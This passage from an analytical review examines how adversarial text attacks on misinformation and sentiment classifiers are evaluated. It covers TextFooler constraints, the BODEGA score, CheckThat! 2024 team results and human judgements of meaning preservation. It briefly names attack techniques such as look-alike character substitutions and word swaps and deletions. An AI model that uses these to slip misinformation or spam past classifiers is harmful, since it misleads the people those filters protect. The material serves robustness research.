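| SNLI entailment | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI entailment | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% |

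TextFooler's success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset when the constraints were tightened. Attacks that preserve meaning are probably possible more often than the low rates suggest, because strict thresholds also reject some good rewrites. Even so, most of TextFooler's apparent success depended on loose constraints. The search method mattered far less. On short film reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time under the loose constraints and 12.0% under the strict ones, compared with 91.1% and 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, and it used more than 40 times as many queries.

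The last column shows a problem for attacks that rewrite whole sentences. These attacks don't replace words one for one, so they have no word pairs to check and must rely on the similarity of the whole text. Used alone, even a whole-text threshold of 0.98 hardly restrained the attack on long reviews. Morris and colleagues chose that threshold from examples that also met the word threshold, so their surveys don't show that it preserves meaning by itself.

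They also assumed that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, and counted the GAN attack among the paraphrase attacks. Perfect paraphrases may preserve meaning, but human ratings show that SCPN and the GAN often produce sentences that aren't perfect paraphrases.

### The BODEGA score

Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, ask how many words of a real news story someone can swap before it loses credibility. Their benchmark, BODEGA, covers partisan news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours, and has no cut-off. Each altered text gets the product of three numbers:

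$$\text{BODEGA} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic score} \times \text{character score}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a language model trained to compare a generated sentence with a reference. The character score is one minus the ratio of single-character edits between the texts to the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts, and failures count as zero.

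Changing "Grease did not have a soundtrack." to "Grease did include a soundtrack." reverses the meaning but takes only seven edits in 33 characters, so the character score is 0.79. If BLEURT gave the pair only 0.50, the product of the two scores would be 0.39. A faithful paraphrase in very different words might get 0.90 from BLEURT but 0.40 for its characters, for a lower product of 0.36.

The score therefore heavily penalizes paraphrase attacks. Across the four tasks, SCPN fooled the classifiers on 41% to 82% of texts, but its BODEGA scores were only 0.00 to 0.11. These low scores are partly deserved. On partisan news articles, SCPN's character score was 0.02, which is lower than unrelated English texts of equal length usually get, so it probably replaced whole articles with a few words. On single sentences from the propaganda task, however, even a perfect semantic score would have raised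 SCPN's total only from 0.11 to about 0.26, well below the 0.46 that BERT-Attack reached by swapping words. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) also uses BODEGA, although a language model's rewrite can change many characters without changing the meaning.

Przybyła and colleagues checked by hand the 20 highest-scoring BERT-Attack examples from each task and judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning. This figure is generous because it covers only the highest-scoring examples and includes those with typing errors or with changes confined to a few unimportant sentences of a long text. Only 29% of the examples were fully synonymous with the original. In 5 of the 20 fact-checking examples and 8 of the 20 rumour examples, the meaning changed so much that the original label might no longer apply.

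### Valid success rates

It is simpler to count only the successes that people accept, as the valid success rate does:

$$\text{valid success rate} = \text{success rate} \times \text{share of successes that keep the meaning}$$

Suppose attack A fools a classifier on 90 of 100 reviews, and readers accept 27 of the 90 rewrites as valid. Attack B fools it on 55 of the 100, and readers accept 44. Ranking the attacks by raw success rate would wrongly put A first, at 90% to 55%, even though B has the higher valid success rate, at 44% to 27%.

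*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition in which six teams attacked classifiers from the BODEGA benchmark and from a new task on COVID-19 misinformation. The organisers took 100 successful examples from each team's attack on a fact-checking RoBERTa model that had been trained to resist attacks. One participant and one organiser judged whether each text had kept its meaning, changed it or stopped making sense, and a third person settled disagreements. The last column of the table gives the share of texts on which the attack fooled the classifier, multiplied by the share of judged examples that kept their meaning.

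| Team and method | Classifier fooled | Semantic score | BODEGA score | Kept the meaning | Approximate valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI, look-alike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |
| MMU_NLP, look-alike characters and word swaps | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz, look-alike characters and split words | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri, word swaps | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
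| OpenFact, word swaps, insertions and merges | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners, word swaps and deletions | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |

Human judges ranked the teams in almost exactly the reverse order of their BODEGA scores. The teams with the best valid success rates relied on character-level changes, such as replacing the letter "l" with the digit "1". These changes keep the wording intact, but we learn little from them about how a classifier handles a paraphrase.

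TextTrojaners had the highest BODEGA score on this task and the lowest share of acceptable texts. The team later published its method as BeamAttack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025). The abstract describes a success rate above 99% that preserves the meaning of the originals, but the paper also reports that the judges found that 7% of the checked samples kept the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.

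Fazla and colleagues offer a likely explanation. BeamAttack takes its substitutes from a language model that fills gaps with words that fit the sentence, whether or not they mean the same as the originals, and antonyms often fit well. The attack can also delete words, which probably accounts for much of the nonsense.

Two features of the scoring hid these failures. First, BeamAttack chooses its final text by BLEURT similarity, which BODEGA also uses to grade it. Second, each fact-checking example consists of a claim and evidence, which BODEGA scores separately and then averages. If an attack leaves the evidence unchanged, the evidence scores about 1, so an average of 0.84 would mean that the claim scored only about 0.68.

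Selection by BLEURT can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenFact used an existing attack, CLARE, whose search doesn't involve BLEURT, and the results were nearly as bad. So BLEURT failed to detect the changes in meaning even when the attack hadn't optimised for it. The test wasn't fully independent, however, because the team had picked CLARE for its high BODEGA scores.

The sample came from the dataset where small changes do the most damage, since changing 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false. An attack that keeps the meaning of 7% of these texts might do much better on long news articles. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes the team's own check of individual changes. About half introduced false information, such as turning a "professional athlete" into a "professional maid", a quarter reversed a negation, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. The team argues that most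 of a text's meaning survived, since the examples averaged six sentences. That argument is reasonable for a news article, but it doesn't help if the altered sentence is the claim being checked.

The judges also disagreed fairly often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 between the first two. That much disagreement makes a gap such as 62% versus 65% meaningless, but it can't explain a gap between 7% and 99%.

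### How readers see altered reviews

Reviews are an easier test because many details can change without affecting the verdict. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (*How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 2023) showed 378 people original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. The altered texts came from nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT. Participants labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They also compared some altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The table shows six of the nine attacks.

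| Text | Readers chose the correct label | Meaning rating | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| IGA, a genetic algorithm | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |

Across all nine attacks, readers gave 71.9% of the altered texts the correct label. But they also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error. For BAE and CLARE, however, accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so readers could barely tell what the original verdict was. CLARE was also the attack behind OpenFact's poor result in a human study of a different task, even though automatic measures rate it highly.

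An adversarial text can keep its label without fully keeping its meaning. Readers labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, but the texts scored 2.47 for preserving meaning, between "somehow" and "almost" on the rating scale.

Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled lightly and heavily altered texts in equal numbers. Meaning ratings fell as attacks changed more words, so the average ratings could be too low for an attack that usually changes only a few. But earlier human evaluations were often tiny. By Dyrmishi and colleagues' count, two judges evaluated TextFooler.

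The study also casts doubt on automatic grammar counts. LanguageTool, the checker that Moraffah and Liu used, found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while readers saw errors in 38.9%.

### From swapped words to rewritten sentences

Most of this evidence concerns word substitution, and the percentages don't carry over to attacks that rewrite whole sentences, which may preserve meaning better or worse. A word-level attack usually fails by choosing a bad substitute. A paraphrasing program or a latent-space decoder can also leave something out, add a claim or describe a different event, as the GAN's sentences did.

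The selection problem carries over because it doesn't depend on how an attack generates its sentences, but thresholds don't carry over. A cut-off of 0.98 may suit texts in which a few words have changed, but it would reject many sound paraphrases. S2B2-Attack's lead in USE similarity is ambiguous for the same reason. Its sentences may be more faithful, or they may just repeat more of the original words. To find out, researchers would have to show people rewrites from each search space without saying which attack produced them. They should also include paraphrases that did not fool the classifier, to separate the generator's ordinary errors from those the attack selects.

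Recent papers still rely on embedding scores. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attack Bangla sentiment classifiers with paraphrases and back-translations. They accept a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original is at least 0.7 under LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the sentences, that LaBSE can overrate the similarity of very short ones, and that one of their published successes changed the meaning.

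The missing check affects Ahmed and colleagues' main comparison. Against classifiers trained to resist attacks, BAE succeeded 54.2% of the time, back-translation 21.5% and paraphrasing 15.3%. They attribute the lower rates to the effort to preserve meaning, and they may be right, given how badly BAE did with English readers. But even if every back-translation kept its meaning, back-translation would have a higher valid success rate than BAE only if fewer than about 40% of BAE's successes kept theirs. Nobody has measured that share for Bangla.

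In 2026, Chen and colleagues still present USE similarity as a measure of how well their attack preserves meaning. Besides checking labels with GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues check whether each text is fully understandable, but a text can pass both checks and still say something different from the original.

### Whether the meaning has to survive

Some attackers don't need to preserve the original meaning. A spammer needs readers to follow the link or call the number, so a rewrite that advertises a different discount in completely different words can still succeed despite a low similarity score. But a link with look-alike characters could pass a human check of meaning and still not work.

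Morris and colleagues accept that the right constraints depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone distributing an illegal copy of a document must preserve its content, but readers won't mind if it has obviously been altered. A plagiarist also needs correct grammar. Dyrmishi and colleagues put more weight on the reader, arguing that fake news, hate speech and phishing are aimed at people, so an altered text is no real threat if it has lost its message or looks computer-generated. They make an exception for systems that involve no people.

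A robustness test requires the correct label to stay the same. Preserving a sentence's meaning usually ensures this, so people don't have to label every new sentence. If people do label them, a sentence with a new meaning can still reveal an error, but it can't show that the classifier treats two equivalent sentences differently.

As with the replacement rules, how much a change in meaning matters depends on the task. A strict test of meaning would discard many real errors on film reviews but few in fact-checking, where changing a name, date or negation often changes the correct answer.
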